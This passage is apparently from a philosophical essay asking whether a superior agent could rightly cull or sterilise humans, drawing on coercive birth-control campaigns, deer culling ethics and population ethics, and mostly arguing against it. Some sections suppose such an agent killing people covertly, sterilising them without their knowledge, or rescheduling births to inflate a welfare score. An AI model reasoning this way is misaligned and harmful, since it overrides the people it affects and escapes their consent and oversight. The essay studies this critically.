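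The government allowed couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, and it now pays parents to have them. Fertility has fallen below one birth per woman anyway. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* reports that the UN projects China will have 633 million people in 2100. That is slightly below the range Song told the country's leaders to aim for, which they no longer want.

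### Peru under Fujimori

Peru's sterilisation programme began as an extension of women's rights. The law didn't allow sterilisation as a method of birth control until 1995, when President Alberto Fujimori had the law changed despite the Catholic Church's opposition. He promised poor women the choices that rich women already had at the UN women's conference in Beijing, and many feminists approved.

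The programme that followed had targets for the number of operations, and health workers who missed them could lose their jobs. Some went from house to house in Andean villages, offering food or threatening fines. Some women who spoke only Quechua signed forms in Spanish, and others learned after giving birth that they had been sterilised. Between 1996 and 2001 doctors sterilised about 272,000 women and 22,000 men, according to Peru's ombudsman. Many had wanted the operation, but thousands of women have since registered as victims of forced sterilisation. The ombudsman linked 18 deaths to the programme. In 2024 the UN committee that monitors women's rights found that Peru had violated the rights of five women who brought a complaint, and called on the state to compensate victims.

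Fertility in Peru fell from about 3.5 births per woman in the mid-1990s to 2.9 in 2000. It had been falling since the 1960s, when it was nearly 7, and it was also falling in neighbouring countries without such a campaign. The programme probably sped up the decline in some poor districts, but the national trend doesn't show by how much.

The promise to poor women wasn't obviously insincere, at least from the new law's supporters. Officials then counted operations instead of asking what each woman wanted. A superior agent that judged its success by a falling birth rate would have the same reason to stop asking.

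### Coils in Greenland

Denmark ruled Greenland as a colony until 1953 and then made it part of the kingdom. Better health care reduced deaths, and the population grew quickly. Danish officials worried about the cost of housing, schools and nurseries, and about the number of children born to unmarried mothers. In the 1960s they began a campaign to fit women with contraceptive coils.

Doctors fitted many of these coils without consent, and some of the patients were schoolgirls of 12 or 13. Naja Lyberth, one of the first to speak publicly, was about 14 when a doctor sent her and her classmates to the hospital. The coils were large for girls who had never given birth, and women have described severe pain, bleeding, infections and, in some cases, infertility. Some didn't know they had a coil until a doctor found it years later. B.T.'s *14 grønlandske kvinder har fået afslag på godtgørelse i spiralsag*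 (2026) reports that health workers also gave women the contraceptive injection Depo-Provera against their will.

An official investigation in 2025 found that at least 4,070 women and girls in Greenland had been fitted with coils by the end of 1970, roughly half of those of childbearing age. Some had asked for one. Fertility fell from about seven births per woman in the mid-1960s to between two and three a decade later, one of the fastest declines anywhere. Greenlanders were also moving to towns and gaining access to other contraceptives, but the coils must account for a large part of the decline.

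The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, and Greenland's head of government, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, apologised in 2025. According to B.T.'s *Folketinget vedtager godtgørelse til grønlandske kvinder som fik opsat spiral* (2026), the Danish parliament voted by a large majority on 27 August 2026 to pay each affected woman 300,000 kroner (about €40,000). B.T. reports that by early November more than 1,000 women had applied and 314 had received an award. The authorities had refused 14. Eleven had already received the same sum by settling a lawsuit, and three had their coils fitted after 1991, when Greenland took over its own health service and continued the practice for a time.

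Forced birth control apparently worked in Greenland, so anyone who opposes it only because it doesn't work has to explain that case. Greenland also shows why it isn't enough to blame the brutality of India's campaign on clumsy officials and expect a more capable agent to use a painless, reversible method. The coils used in Greenland were reversible, at least in principle. Better ones would have spared the girls pain and infection, which would have mattered a great deal, but they would still have left women unable to have children they wanted, for reasons nobody had discussed with them. A perfect method would also make it easier to do this without their ever finding out.

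The campaign also does not seem to have been for the women's own good. Greenland was not short of food, and the savings on schools and housing went largely to the Danish state. Some women surely benefited from contraception, but offering it would have given them the same benefit.

### Kerala without force

Amartya Sen, an economist who has written on famine, argued in *Population: Delusion and Reality* (1994) that governments can reduce births about as fast by giving people more freedom as by taking it away. He contrasted "override", in which the state decides how many children people may have, with "collaboration", in which it gives them schools, health care and contraceptives and relies on them to decide sensibly.

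Sen expected collaboration to work for several reasons. Parents who trust that their children will survive don't need to have extra ones in case some die. Girls who stay at school marry later, and women who can earn money lose more income if they spend years on pregnancies and infants. Since women bear most of the burden of frequent births, families tend to have fewer children when women have more say. Mamta Murthi, Anne-Catherine Guio and Jean Drèze found support for this in 1995 when they compared 296 Indian districts. Even after they allowed for other differences, fertility was lower where more women could read and where more worked outside the home.

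His main example was Kerala, a state in southern India with good schools and clinics and 29 million people. In 1979, as China was introducing its one-child policy, women in Kerala had 3.0 children on average and women in China had 2.8. By 1991 the average was 1.8 in Kerala and 2.0 in China, though Kerala had not fined anyone for a second child. Infant girls in Kerala were about as likely to survive as boys, whereas in China girls were more likely to die than boys.

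The comparison has weaknesses. Kerala had long had high female literacy and communities that traced descent through mothers, so other places can't simply copy what it did. Its programme also involved some pressure. In July 1971, a camp in its Ernakulam district performed more than 60,000 vasectomies, paying poor men in cash and food. Starting the comparison in 1979 also favours Kerala, because it leaves out China's fastest decline, when births fell by three per woman in nine years. Kerala never matched that pace.

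Iran provides better evidence on speed. In the late 1980s its government, alarmed by a census, began offering free contraceptives through village clinics, while many more rural girls were going to school. Fertility fell from about 5.5 births per woman in 1988 to 2.8 in 1996 and about 2 in 2000, nearly as fast as in China in the 1970s. The government withdrew some benefits from families after a third child, but it didn't force anyone to have an operation or an abortion.

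So Sen was probably right that force is rarely necessary, though a ruthless enough government can sometimes lower birth rates a few years sooner. Those years would hardly matter to a superior agent that had decades to act and could build schools and clinics instead.

### Hardin and Conly on limits people set for themselves

The two best-known philosophical cases for limiting births allow coercion. Hardin made one of them in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it but shares the losses from overgrazing with the others, so each herdsman keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought having children in a welfare state was similar, because parents have the child they want while everyone shares the costs.

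He didn't think appeals to conscience would help. People who responded to them would have fewer children than people who ignored them, so conscientious people would become rarer over the generations. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". Taxes and parking fines are examples. Most people would rather not pay, but they support a rule that makes everyone pay because they think having no rule would be worse.

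This is a good account of why a free person might vote to restrict their own freedom. Hardin's factual assumption is weaker, because in most of the world people have cut their families to about two children or fewer without any such agreement. Children are also unlike cows in that parents bear much of the cost of raising them. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources, found that herders and fishermen often agree on limits and enforce them without an outside authority. A majority can also agree to coerce a minority that never consented, which is a danger when the majority is rich and the large families are poor.

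Sarah Conly argues more carefully in *One Child: Do We Have a Right to More?* (2016). She accepts that people have a strong interest in raising a family, which may give them a right to have a child. But she argues that one child is enough to satisfy that interest, just as a right to food isn't a right to unlimited food. Even if people did have a right to more children, she argues, it wouldn't entitle them to seriously harm others, and a growing population seriously harms the people who will live with the damaged climate. Conly has also defended paternalism in general, but this argument doesn't depend on it, since the law would be protecting other people from the parents' choice.

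She rules out forced abortion and forced sterilisation. She says governments should begin with education, free contraception and incentives and, if those fail, use penalties such as fines. Fines fall hardest on the poor, so they would have to rise with income.

The weakest part of Conly's case is the claim that a second child does enough harm to justify a legal limit. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and after three generations there would be an eighth as many births. That would reduce *P*, but mostly after the decades in which the world has to cut its emissions. It would also leave each worker with many more old people to support. Conly can reply that the limit need only be temporary, and that the damage is grave enough for people to act on all three terms of the identity. But fertility is already at about replacement and falling, so it is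 hard to show that a legal limit would achieve much that isn't happening anyway.

Even someone who fully accepts both arguments has no reason yet to accept a superior agent's programme. Hardin's coercion is legitimate because the people it binds have agreed to it, and a society would adopt Conly's law, enforce it on itself and be able to repeal it. Indian voters could remove Indira Gandhi once she called an election, and China's government could drop its policy when it changed its mind about how many people it wanted. If humans voted for a limit and asked the superior agent to administer it, the agent would be working for them. But humans haven't asked the agent in the argument to act, just as the deer never agreed to Hardin's manager.

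## If people may cull deer, may a superior being cull people?

Most people who accept deer culls don't think it matters that deer can't consent, but they would think consent mattered a great deal if people were being culled. To answer premise 6 of the argument, they need to name a difference between deer and people that justifies treating the two cases differently. Environmental philosophers have argued about a version of this problem since the 1980s, because conservationists shoot animals to protect land that people damage far more.

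### Leopold's maxim and human numbers

Leopold's essay "The Land Ethic" (1949) describes people as members of a community that also includes soils, waters, plants and animals. Its maxim is that an act is right if it helps to keep that community whole, stable and beautiful, and wrong if it does the reverse. A manager can use the maxim to justify shooting deer that are stripping a hillside. But people strip vegetation from far more land than deer do, and the maxim makes no exception for them, so it could also be used to justify culling people.

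Callicott, later the land ethic's best-known defender, embraced this in 1980. He wrote that the preciousness of a single deer is "inversely proportional to the population of the species", and that environmentalists, however reluctantly, apply the same logic to people. He suggested that because people are omnivores, there should perhaps be about twice as many of them as bears, allowing for differences in size. There are probably a little over a million bears alive today, so his standard would allow roughly two or three million people. He called a human population of more than four billion a disaster for the rest of nature. He did not propose killing anyone, but wildlife managers use the same kind of reasoning to justify killing deer.

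In *The land ethic*, Callicott quotes William Aiken as writing in 1984 that, from the land ethic's point of view, humans have a duty to "eliminate 90 per cent of our numbers". Aiken was describing what he thought the land ethic implied, not recommending it. His essay also surveyed human-centred and animal liberation approaches to farming, and Callicott counts him among the land ethic's critics.

Regan, whose theory of rights forbids sacrificing individuals for the good of a whole, called the land ethic a kind of "environmental fascism". Frederick Ferré pointed out that Leopold's maxim would require us to exterminate excess people. Applying Hardin's "should" about deer to humans has the same consequence.

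Such a cull would be for the sake of the ecosystem, not for humanity's own good. But the critics' challenge has the same form as premise 6. Anyone who defends shooting deer because there are too many of them has to explain why the same reason wouldn't justify shooting people.

### Callicott's two rules

Callicott later agreed that an ethic with this implication would be monstrous, but denied that Leopold's had it. Leopold had called each stage in the growth of ethics an "accretion", meaning an addition to the earlier stages. A person who recognises duties to the land still has to respect human rights, just as someone who becomes a citizen still has duties to their parents.

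These duties can conflict, and Leopold never explained how to rank them. Callicott proposed two rules:

- Closeness: duties to older and more intimate communities come before duties to newer and more impersonal ones.
- Stronger interests: duties that protect a stronger interest come before duties that protect a weaker one.

Parents may put their own children first because they are close to them. The rule of stronger interests limits this preference, so parents shouldn't give their children many luxuries while other children in the town lack food.

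Callicott applies the rules to Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man in occupied France, who must either stay with his mother or leave to fight the Nazis. His closer tie is to his mother, which favours staying. But she would suffer only despair if he left, whereas the existence of France is at stake, so the stronger interest outweighs the closer tie and he should go. If his mother were Jewish and would die in a concentration camp unless he stayed to hide her, he should stay.

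The philosopher Gary Varner objected that putting those closest to us first would always favour people over nature. An environmentalist would have to vote against protecting the spotted owl if loggers would lose their jobs. Callicott replies that the owl's interest is stronger and takes priority, because it faces extinction, which he compares to genocide, while the loggers can find other work. But if saving millions of 400-year-old trees meant killing thousands of 40-year-old loggers, closeness would favour the loggers, and the rule about stronger interests would not change that.

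He doesn't explain how to compare a human life with the survival of a species. If extinction is anything like genocide, the interests on nature's side are strong too, and it isn't clear that a few thousand human lives would outweigh them unless our closeness to other humans also counts. His second version of Sartre's story also suggests that closeness is needed. In it, France is still in danger, but the young man should stay because a life is at stake and it is his mother's.

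### A judge from outside the community

A superior agent may not be close to humans. An enhanced human would have parents and neighbours, so Callicott's rule of closeness would apply to that person as it does to anyone else. But an alien would have its own family and civilisation, and would share with humans at most a very wide community that also includes deer. It would therefore have to weigh human lives against the survival of other species by comparing only how strong the interests are.

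An alien could also use Callicott's argument for killing deer to justify killing people. Murder is always wrong in a human community, but Callicott says that what is wrong between humans need not be wrong between members of the biotic community, where one member lives by another's death. He thinks people can kill their fellow members respectfully, depending on the reason and the method.

Humans might hope to join the alien's community. Callicott bases the land ethic on the moral psychology of Darwin and David Hume, who both thought ethics spreads as societies grow. Darwin wrote that once people feel sympathy for a whole nation of strangers, only an "artificial barrier" keeps them from extending it to all nations and races. An alien might in time extend its sympathy to humans. But Hume thought the rules of justice spread when societies deal with each other for mutual benefit, and a far superior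 agent might have nothing to gain from dealing with people.

Hume considered nearly this case in 1751, in the book that Callicott draws on. He imagined creatures that live among humans and can reason, but are too weak to resist or to make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them nothing in justice. Someone who plans a painless cull can claim to be treating its victims gently, as Hume requires.

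So Callicott's reply explains why a person who accepts the land ethic needn't start killing people. It gives much less protection against a being that is not one of us, because it relies on loyalties that such a being may not share.

### Elephants, humans and Lötter's scale

Lötter compares elephants and people without relying on closeness. The human population rose from about 1.5 billion in 1895 to 5.4 billion in 1991, while the African elephant population fell from perhaps 20 million to about 700,000 over the twentieth century. If environmental harm were the only test, managers would have a much better reason to cull people than elephants. Lötter exempts people because he ranks species by the complexity of their minds and behaviour.

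Elephants rank near the top of the animal kingdom on this scale, which is why he attaches so many conditions to culling them. But they don't rank high enough to rule out culling when an ecosystem is at stake.

A superior agent could use the same scale and conclude that humans compare to it as elephants compare to humans, with rich inner lives that are still far simpler than its own. It might then cull humans under all of Lötter's conditions, including killing whole families together and sparing any humans its researchers had grown fond of. To rule this out, Lötter would need to say that human minds are complex enough for full protection, not merely more complex than elephants' minds.

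### Do people follow one rule for animals and another for humans?

Many people would say that they apply different moral rules to animals and humans, a position Nozick called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson came close to it in 1990 when she wrote that it would be permissible to kill one chicken to save five. If most people think this way, premise 5 has wide support, and a superior agent could claim to be following the human example when it weighs human lives the way people weigh chickens' lives.

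*Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) reports a pretest and ten studies that tested whether people do think this way. The 4,662 participants were mostly Americans taking part online.

In the first study, 905 people read about a rare virus that was about to kill 100 individuals. The only way to find a vaccine was to infect and kill ten healthy ones that would otherwise have lived. Each participant read about either humans or one of five animal species, and rated the killing from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). The average rating was 2.85 for humans, and for animals it ranged from 4.33 for pandas to 4.85 for pigs. When asked how many lives the ten deaths would have to save to be right, 65% said that no number of humans would justify killing ten humans, while only 25% said the same about pigs.

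The difference between animals and humans appeared again in later studies with other dilemmas and species. The table gives average ratings on the same scale.

| Participants | What they judged | Animals | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Flipping a switch so that a trolley kills one instead of five | 5.03 (zebras) | 4.19 |
| | Pushing one off a bridge to stop the trolley and save five | 3.95 (zebras) | 2.86 |
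| 142 | Killing 10 to save 100 of the same species | 5.04 (pigs) | 4.12 |
| 233 | Killing 10 to save 100, where the humans have lower mental capacities than the animals | 4.43 (chimpanzees) | 3.47 |
| 201 | Killing 10 to save 100, where the humans can't feel pain | 3.80 (puppies) | 3.10 |

People also acted on these views. The researchers told 200 students in Oxford about a planned medical experiment that would hurt 50 piglets or 50 human infants to help thousands of others of the same species. Both the experiment and the group campaigning against it were fictional. When the experiment involved infants, 38% of the students spent time writing arguments for the campaign, compared with 19% when it involved pigs. Students also gave the campaign more of their £3 payment when the experiment involved infants, an average of 52p compared with 21p.

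These results don't fit Nozick's formula. A strict utilitarian about pigs would give the vaccine experiment a 7, but the average rating was closer to 4, the point marked "neither right nor wrong". This may partly reflect how people use rating scales, because in another study they gave only 5.83 to destroying ten paintings or chairs to save a hundred. But the rating for animals was still clearly lower, at 4.70. Kahane and Caviola conclude in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* that ordinary people accept moral limits on harming animals for a greater good, but much weaker ones than those protecting humans.

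The researchers then tested what weakens the limits. They invented an alien species, the Atlans, and asked 625 people about killing ten of them to save a hundred. Some participants read that Atlans had language, culture and long-term plans, while others read that they acted on instinct. Participants gave the thinking Atlans only slightly more protection, with average ratings of about 3.9 compared with 4.4. To the researchers' surprise, whether Atlans could feel pain made no difference.

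So people seem to give weight to intelligence in itself. But intelligence can't explain the whole difference in how they treat animals and humans, since participants protected severely impaired patients more than chimpanzees they considered more intelligent. Caviola and colleagues attribute part of the difference to speciesism, a preference for humans just because they are human. A superior agent might also prefer its own kind.

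None of the studies asked about beings more intelligent than humans. Premise 5 is partly a claim about what people accept, which a survey can show, though it can't establish which killings are right. Many participants were uneasy about killing ten animals even to save a hundred from certain death, and that is usually a much better reason to kill them than improving the grazing for a herd.

### What if culling deer is wrong too?

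Someone who finds no relevant difference between deer and people can conclude that nobody should cull deer or people. Regan's theory leads to this conclusion, as does a version of Kant's ethics that covers animals. *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* argues from Kant that people have no right to perform painful, invasive or fatal experiments on animals. If so, it is hard to see how a superior agent could have the right to use people.

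On this view, the agent's intelligence makes no difference. A rule that forbids killing a healthy deer so that other deer have enough to eat also forbids any agent from killing a healthy person so that other people have enough to eat. The rule can still allow the agent to end the life of someone in agony who wants to die, just as it can allow a ranger to shoot a koala with burnt lungs.

The rule seriously hinders conservation. Callicott notes that the most direct way to save an endangered plant is often to kill the feral animals that are eating it. Someone who won't allow this has to rely on fences, relocation or contraception, and accept that the plant may die out if these methods fail.

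But there is also a strong argument for treating animals better. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, observes that most people would allow surgeons to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but nobody would allow them to kill a human for this purpose, even one with lower mental capacities than the chimpanzee. He thinks no one has satisfactorily explained how both beliefs can be right. Many philosophers who raised this problem assumed that all humans must be protected and concluded that people should treat animals much better. People who would rather protect some humans less can't complain if a superior agent does the same.

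### Equal weight for equal interests

Peter Singer also rejects ranking beings morally by intelligence or species, but he doesn't forbid culling. As Sencerz explains, Singer proposed in the 1970s that all sentient beings should have the same basic moral status. On this view, if a deer, a person and a superior agent feel the same amount of pain, their pain matters equally.

This doesn't make every death equally bad. Singer thinks it is usually worse to kill a being that knows it has a future and has made plans for it. If the agent could look forward to a thousand years of deep understanding and joy, its death might be a greater loss than a human's, and a rescuer who could save only one might have to choose the agent. But the agent in this argument isn't in danger and wants nothing for itself, so the size of its interests is irrelevant.

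Singer is a utilitarian, so he would have to approve of culling people if it had the best results, whether a superior agent or a human government did it. The agent's better forecasts might make it more likely to be right about the results, but they wouldn't give it a permission that others lack.

Culling people would also have very different results from culling deer. Unlike deer, people who survived a cull would know that another was coming, and every family would dread it. Many would mourn for decades or fight back. A utilitarian can therefore accept a deer cull and oppose a human one without ranking people above deer.

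This defence fails if the agent can avoid those side effects, perhaps by making the killings look like natural deaths or by sterilising people without their knowledge. Each victim would still lose a future, or the chance to have children, but the dread would disappear. On Singer's view, whether that was wrong would depend on whether the gains outweighed the losses. Anyone who thinks people should be protected even when the gains are greater needs a different theory.

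### A threshold that people have already crossed

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher who has written on human enhancement, thinks a being crosses a threshold of moral status if it can answer to reasons. People can hear a reason, weigh it, and reject it or act on it, and others can hold them responsible for what they do. In his view, anyone dealing with people therefore has to reason with them instead of manipulating them like objects, and may coerce them only in ways that take account of this ability. Deer can't give or answer reasons, so a manager who shoots them isn't ignoring an ability they have. This difference between deer and people would remain however intelligent the superior being was.

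A superior agent would reason better than any human, but it would only have crossed the same threshold by a wider margin. According to Agar (2012), Buchanan accepts that persons may improve their mental and physical powers but denies that this can raise their moral status. If Buchanan is right, the agent can't treat people as managers treat deer. It has to tell them about the coming famine and listen to what they say.

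It looks suspicious that humans have come up with a theory in which moral status rises through the animal kingdom and stops rising at humans. People would be safer if the theory were true, but that isn't evidence for it. And if crossing one threshold raises a being's status, crossing another might raise it again.

Buchanan replies that his opponents have to say where the other threshold is. If they can't, they must either give up the idea or let status rise with every small improvement in reasoning. Status would then have countless levels, and some ordinary adults would presumably rank above others. Few people want to believe that a physicist's life deserves more protection than a bricklayer's.

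His threshold also does more than favour humans, because it marks the point at which a being can follow another's explanation and answer it. This ability affects how anyone should treat that being. An agent may have abilities that humans can't imagine, but it can still explain itself to them.

A more serious weakness is that the threshold protects only persons, which leaves out some humans. Infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities can't answer to reasons. Infants will normally develop the ability, and McMahan notes that most people give moral weight to such potential. But he also discusses people born without that potential. Buchanan's threshold alone doesn't explain why an agent that spared everyone else should spare them. Most people are certain that it should, so they need another principle.

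### Beings above persons

Other philosophers think moral status can keep rising. Shelly Kagan argued in *How to Count Animals* (2019) that beings with more developed minds have a higher status, and that animals have rights, but weaker ones than people's. McMahan has worried that greatly enhanced beings could leave ordinary people open to sacrifice. Agar argues that beings with a higher status than persons, which he calls "post-persons", are possible and that it would be bad to create them.

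Agar's reason is that ordinary people would lose some of their protection. Douglas (2012) explains in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* that, on Agar's view, scientists might be allowed to use ordinary people in lethal experiments to develop medicines for post-persons. Agar supports this with the example of rhesus monkeys, which are probably worse off because humans exist. He expects people to be worse off if post-persons exist.

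Douglas agrees that post-persons are possible but thinks humans' treatment of monkeys is a poor guide to how post-persons would treat people. Humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would treat people only in morally justified ways. Agar would therefore need to know how monkeys would fare among humans who never wronged them and perhaps had to compensate them for any harm. The same criticism applies to the deer. Past culls are a guide to what a perfectly just agent would do only if the managers acted justly, and their record at Kruger gives some reason to doubt that they did.

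Douglas also argues that creating post-persons might be right even if it made people worse off. He compares it to adding humans to a world that contains only other animals. This would make many of the animals worse off, but it isn't obviously wrong, because human lives can be so rich. Douglas (2013) adds in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* that ordinary people could become less immune to permissible harm without the overall distribution of that immunity getting worse.

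### Would a higher being lower human status?

The superior agent could rank above humans without humans falling to the level of deer. If humans have strong protection because they can reason, make plans and care about their own lives, that reason still applies after the agent arrives, since they can still do all of these things.

People would lose their protection only if it had depended on their being the highest beings around, which is hard to believe. Before humans evolved, some other animal was the most intelligent on Earth, and that didn't make it inviolable. And if every superior agent died out, deer and humans would have the same claims as before.

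What might change is how much others may take from humans for the agent's benefit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the 1974 book that contains his formula, Nozick asked whether beings from another galaxy might stand to people as people think they stand to animals. He distinguished three kinds of moral status:

- Nobody may sacrifice the being for the sake of any other.
- Others may sacrifice it for beings higher up the scale, but not for beings at its own level.
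- Others may sacrifice it for beings at its own level as well as for higher ones.

The formula gives animals the weakest protection, since it allows people to kill one deer for the sake of other deer. Most people assume that humans have the strongest protection, but Nozick suggested that they might have the intermediate level. Perhaps the familiar rule against using people only forbids using them for the sake of other people.

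If humans would have an intermediate moral status, which allows sacrificing them for higher beings but not for each other, Agar is right to fear post-persons who need human subjects for medical experiments. But the superior agent in this argument wants to kill some humans so that others will have enough to eat. The intermediate status forbids this, because the humans who benefit are at the same level as those killed. Strangely, the agent might have a better defence if it killed people for its own benefit.

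To justify a cull for humanity's own good, the agent would have to show that people may be sacrificed for one another's benefit as readily as deer may be under Nozick's formula. It can't show this by pointing to its own intelligence. If people may be sacrificed that readily, a human government with a good enough forecast may cull them too.

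## May some be killed or sterilised so that the rest live better?

Suppose the superior agent is right that people will soon run out of resources, and that if it kills some of them or prevents births, the others will live much better. To decide whether it may do this, we still need to know how to compare a few good lives with many poor ones, and whether a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another.

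### Ten billion lives or five billion

Suppose we score how well a whole life goes, with 0 for a life no better than never existing and 10 for an excellent one. If the agent does nothing, the next generation will be 10 billion people who each score 4. They will often be hungry but have lives worth living. If the agent halves the number of births, there will be 5 billion people who each score 7. Halving births therefore lowers total welfare from 40 billion to 35 billion but raises the average from 4 to 7.

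On the total view, the best population is the one with the largest sum of welfare. If halving the births would raise average welfare from 4 to 7, the sum would fall from 40 billion to 35 billion, so the agent should leave people alone. But if the average would rise to 9, the sum would be 45 billion, and the agent should halve the births. The sums are equal when the smaller generation's average is 8. On the average view, halving the births is an improvement at either 7 or 9, because both are higher than 4.

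On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Suppose the 5 billion people in the smaller generation would have been born either way. Each of them gains 3, and the other 5 billion never exist, so they lose nothing. (An anti-natalist, who thinks that creating new beings is wrong, or bad for those beings, would count the missing births as harms avoided.) But the agent's programme would probably change who is born, as a cull does with deer, and then no member of the next generation is better off because of it. The people it clearly affects are those it sterilised, many of whom lose the children they wanted.

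Killing gives different results. Suppose the 10 billion people are already alive, and the rest of each person's life will contain 4 units of welfare. The agent painlessly kills half of them, which raises the figure for each survivor to 7. The average over all 10 billion still falls to 3.5, because the dead lose all the welfare they would have had. It rises to 7 only if the dead are left out. Grill (2023) points out in *The Sum of Averages* that the total and the average rank outcomes the same way whenever the number of people is fixed. They can therefore differ about births, but not about which of the people already alive should go on living.

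The table shows the results, with totals, gains and losses in billions. The last row adds up the gains and losses of people who exist either way.

| | Half the births, 7 each | Half the births, 9 each | Half killed, survivors at 7 | Half killed, survivors at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Worse: 35, not 40 | Better: 45, not 40 | Worse: 35, not 40 | Better: 45, not 40 |
| Average view | Better: 7, not 4 | Better: 9, not 4 | Worse: 3.5, not 4 | Better: 4.5, not 4 |
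| Person-affecting view | Better: gain of 15, no loss | Better: gain of 25, no loss | Worse: gain of 15, loss of 20 | Better: gain of 25, loss of 20 |

These figures leave out grief, fear and the wishes of would-be parents, all of which count against the agent.

On the total view, it makes no difference in itself whether the agent kills someone or prevents a birth, if the same amount of welfare is lost. Many people find this hard to accept. *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources*, a forum post, gives it as one of two reasons for rejecting total utilitarianism, objecting that the theory "sees no problem with painlessly killing someone by surprise" if someone equally happy is born as well. The other reason is what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the total view, 200 billion people at welfare level 1 are better than 10 billion at level 10, even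 though lives at level 1 are barely worth living. A superior agent that accepted this might well want more humans rather than fewer.

### Does the average view favour killing unhappy people?

Philosophers, including Thomas Hurka in 1982 and Parfit, have long objected that the average view favours killing anyone who is worse off than average. Killing them raises the average wellbeing of those left, as it did when a manager shot the two worst-off of four deer. An agent that followed this view could kill the less happy half of even a very happy population to raise the average, and then do the same to those left.

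Grill replies that we should average welfare over whole lives, not over how well people are doing at the moment. A dead person still counts, usually with a lower number, because a shorter life tends to contain less good. If being shot halves the lifetime welfare of each of the two deer, the herd goes from 8, 8, 2 and 2 to 8, 8, 1 and 1, and the average falls from 5 to 4.5. An early death can also raise the average, most obviously when the rest of someone's life would be bad for them overall. Grill accepts that such a death would make things better, but not that anyone should therefore cause it.

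The reply depends on how we count lives when averaging welfare. Grill imagines two people, one of whom lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. The other will either live to 80 with a welfare of 50 or die at 70 with 48. If we average the lifetime welfare of everyone alive in each year and add up the yearly averages, the early death comes out better by 130 points. It is worse for the person who dies, but it removes their lower score from the last ten averages. Grill therefore counts each life only once, in the period when it begins.

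He builds his own theory on this, averaging the welfare of the people born in each period and then adding up the averages. On the ordinary average view, whether it is good for a child to be born today depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Grill's version avoids this. But Tarsney, Geruso and Spears show in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that it can rank one outcome above another even when the same people exist in both and everyone is worse off in the first.

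Suppose, for example, that two babies born this year will have lives worth 10 and 6, and the only baby born next year will have a life worth 2. The yearly averages are 8 and 2, totalling 10. Now suppose the agent delays the birth of the baby whose life would be worth 6 until next year, perhaps by freezing the embryo, and all three lives go slightly worse, at 9, 5 and 1. The averages are now 9 and 3, totalling 12. An agent that relied on this measure could raise its score by rescheduling births while harming everybody.

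Grill himself has doubts about averaging the welfare of people who already exist. It seems wrong that helping someone should be worth half as much because there are twice as many people. He finds averaging more plausible for future people, because we may care that later generations live well without caring how many people they contain. Many people probably think something similar, which would explain why preventing births seems so much less serious than killing. But averaging only for future people doesn't rule out killing, since culling half of humanity counts as an improvement under all three views if the survivors reach 9.

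### The person who loses is not the person who gains

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, traces this kind of reasoning to a mistaken comparison between a person and a society. One person can sensibly accept a loss now for a bigger gain later. Utilitarians apply the same rule to a whole society, so that a big enough gain for some people makes up for a loss to others. Rawls thinks they do this by imagining an impartial spectator with perfect sympathy, who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and then tries to satisfy as many of them as possible. Because this treats many people as one, Rawls concludes that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

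At its best, the superior agent would be much like this spectator. It might understand every human life from the inside and care about all of them equally. That would make it better at adding up welfare, but Rawls objects to the adding itself, so greater wisdom and kindness don't answer his objection.

Nozick makes a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. When someone goes to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, the same person suffers and benefits. But humanity, like a herd of deer, is made up of separate individuals. If the agent kills some people so that others can eat, it uses the first group to benefit the second, and talk of an overall social good hides this. A person who dies for the others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

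Utilitarians deny that they treat different people as if they were one person. R. M. Hare, quoted in *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005), argued that equal concern for everyone just means giving equal weight to everyone's interests, which is what utilitarians do. Thomas Nagel writes in *Reading Nozick* (1981) that nobody needs the "silly idea of a social entity" to compare gains and losses. Most people already believe that it is worse for ten people to be harmed than for one person to suffer a similar harm.

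Hare and Nagel are right that we can compare what happens to different people. A doctor who gives the only dose of a medicine to the patient it will help most still recognises that the patients are separate people. But this shows only that one outcome can be better than another. Rawls and Nozick can agree that a world of 5 billion people with a welfare of 9 each is better than one of 10 billion with a welfare of 4 each, and still deny that anyone may bring about the better world by killing people who get nothing in return.

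T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is one way to take that denial further. It holds that an act is right if it can be justified to each person separately. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that this means comparing individual complaints one at a time, so no number of spared headaches can outweigh a death. If the survivors of a cull reach 7, each of them gains 3 and each person killed loses 4, so the victims have the stronger complaint however many survivors there are. If the survivors reach 9, each gains more than a victim loses. Most contractualists would probably still side with the victims, because the victims end up dead, while the others would have had lives worth living without the cull.

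### One in ten, chosen by lot

A cleverer plan would be good for each person separately. Suppose a famine will kill half of humanity, and nobody can tell which half. If the agent kills one person in ten at random, the rest will have enough to eat, so everyone's chance of survival rises from 50% to 90%. The agent no longer has to argue that one person's gain makes up for another's loss, because before the draw the plan improves everyone's prospects, including those of the people it kills.

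Harris (1975), in *The Survival Lottery*, described a smaller version. One patient will die without a new heart and another without new lungs, and a healthy person's organs would save both. The patients propose giving everyone a number. Whenever transplants could save two or more people and no organs were available, a computer would pick a donor at random, and doctors would kill that person. Everyone might then have a better chance of living to old age.

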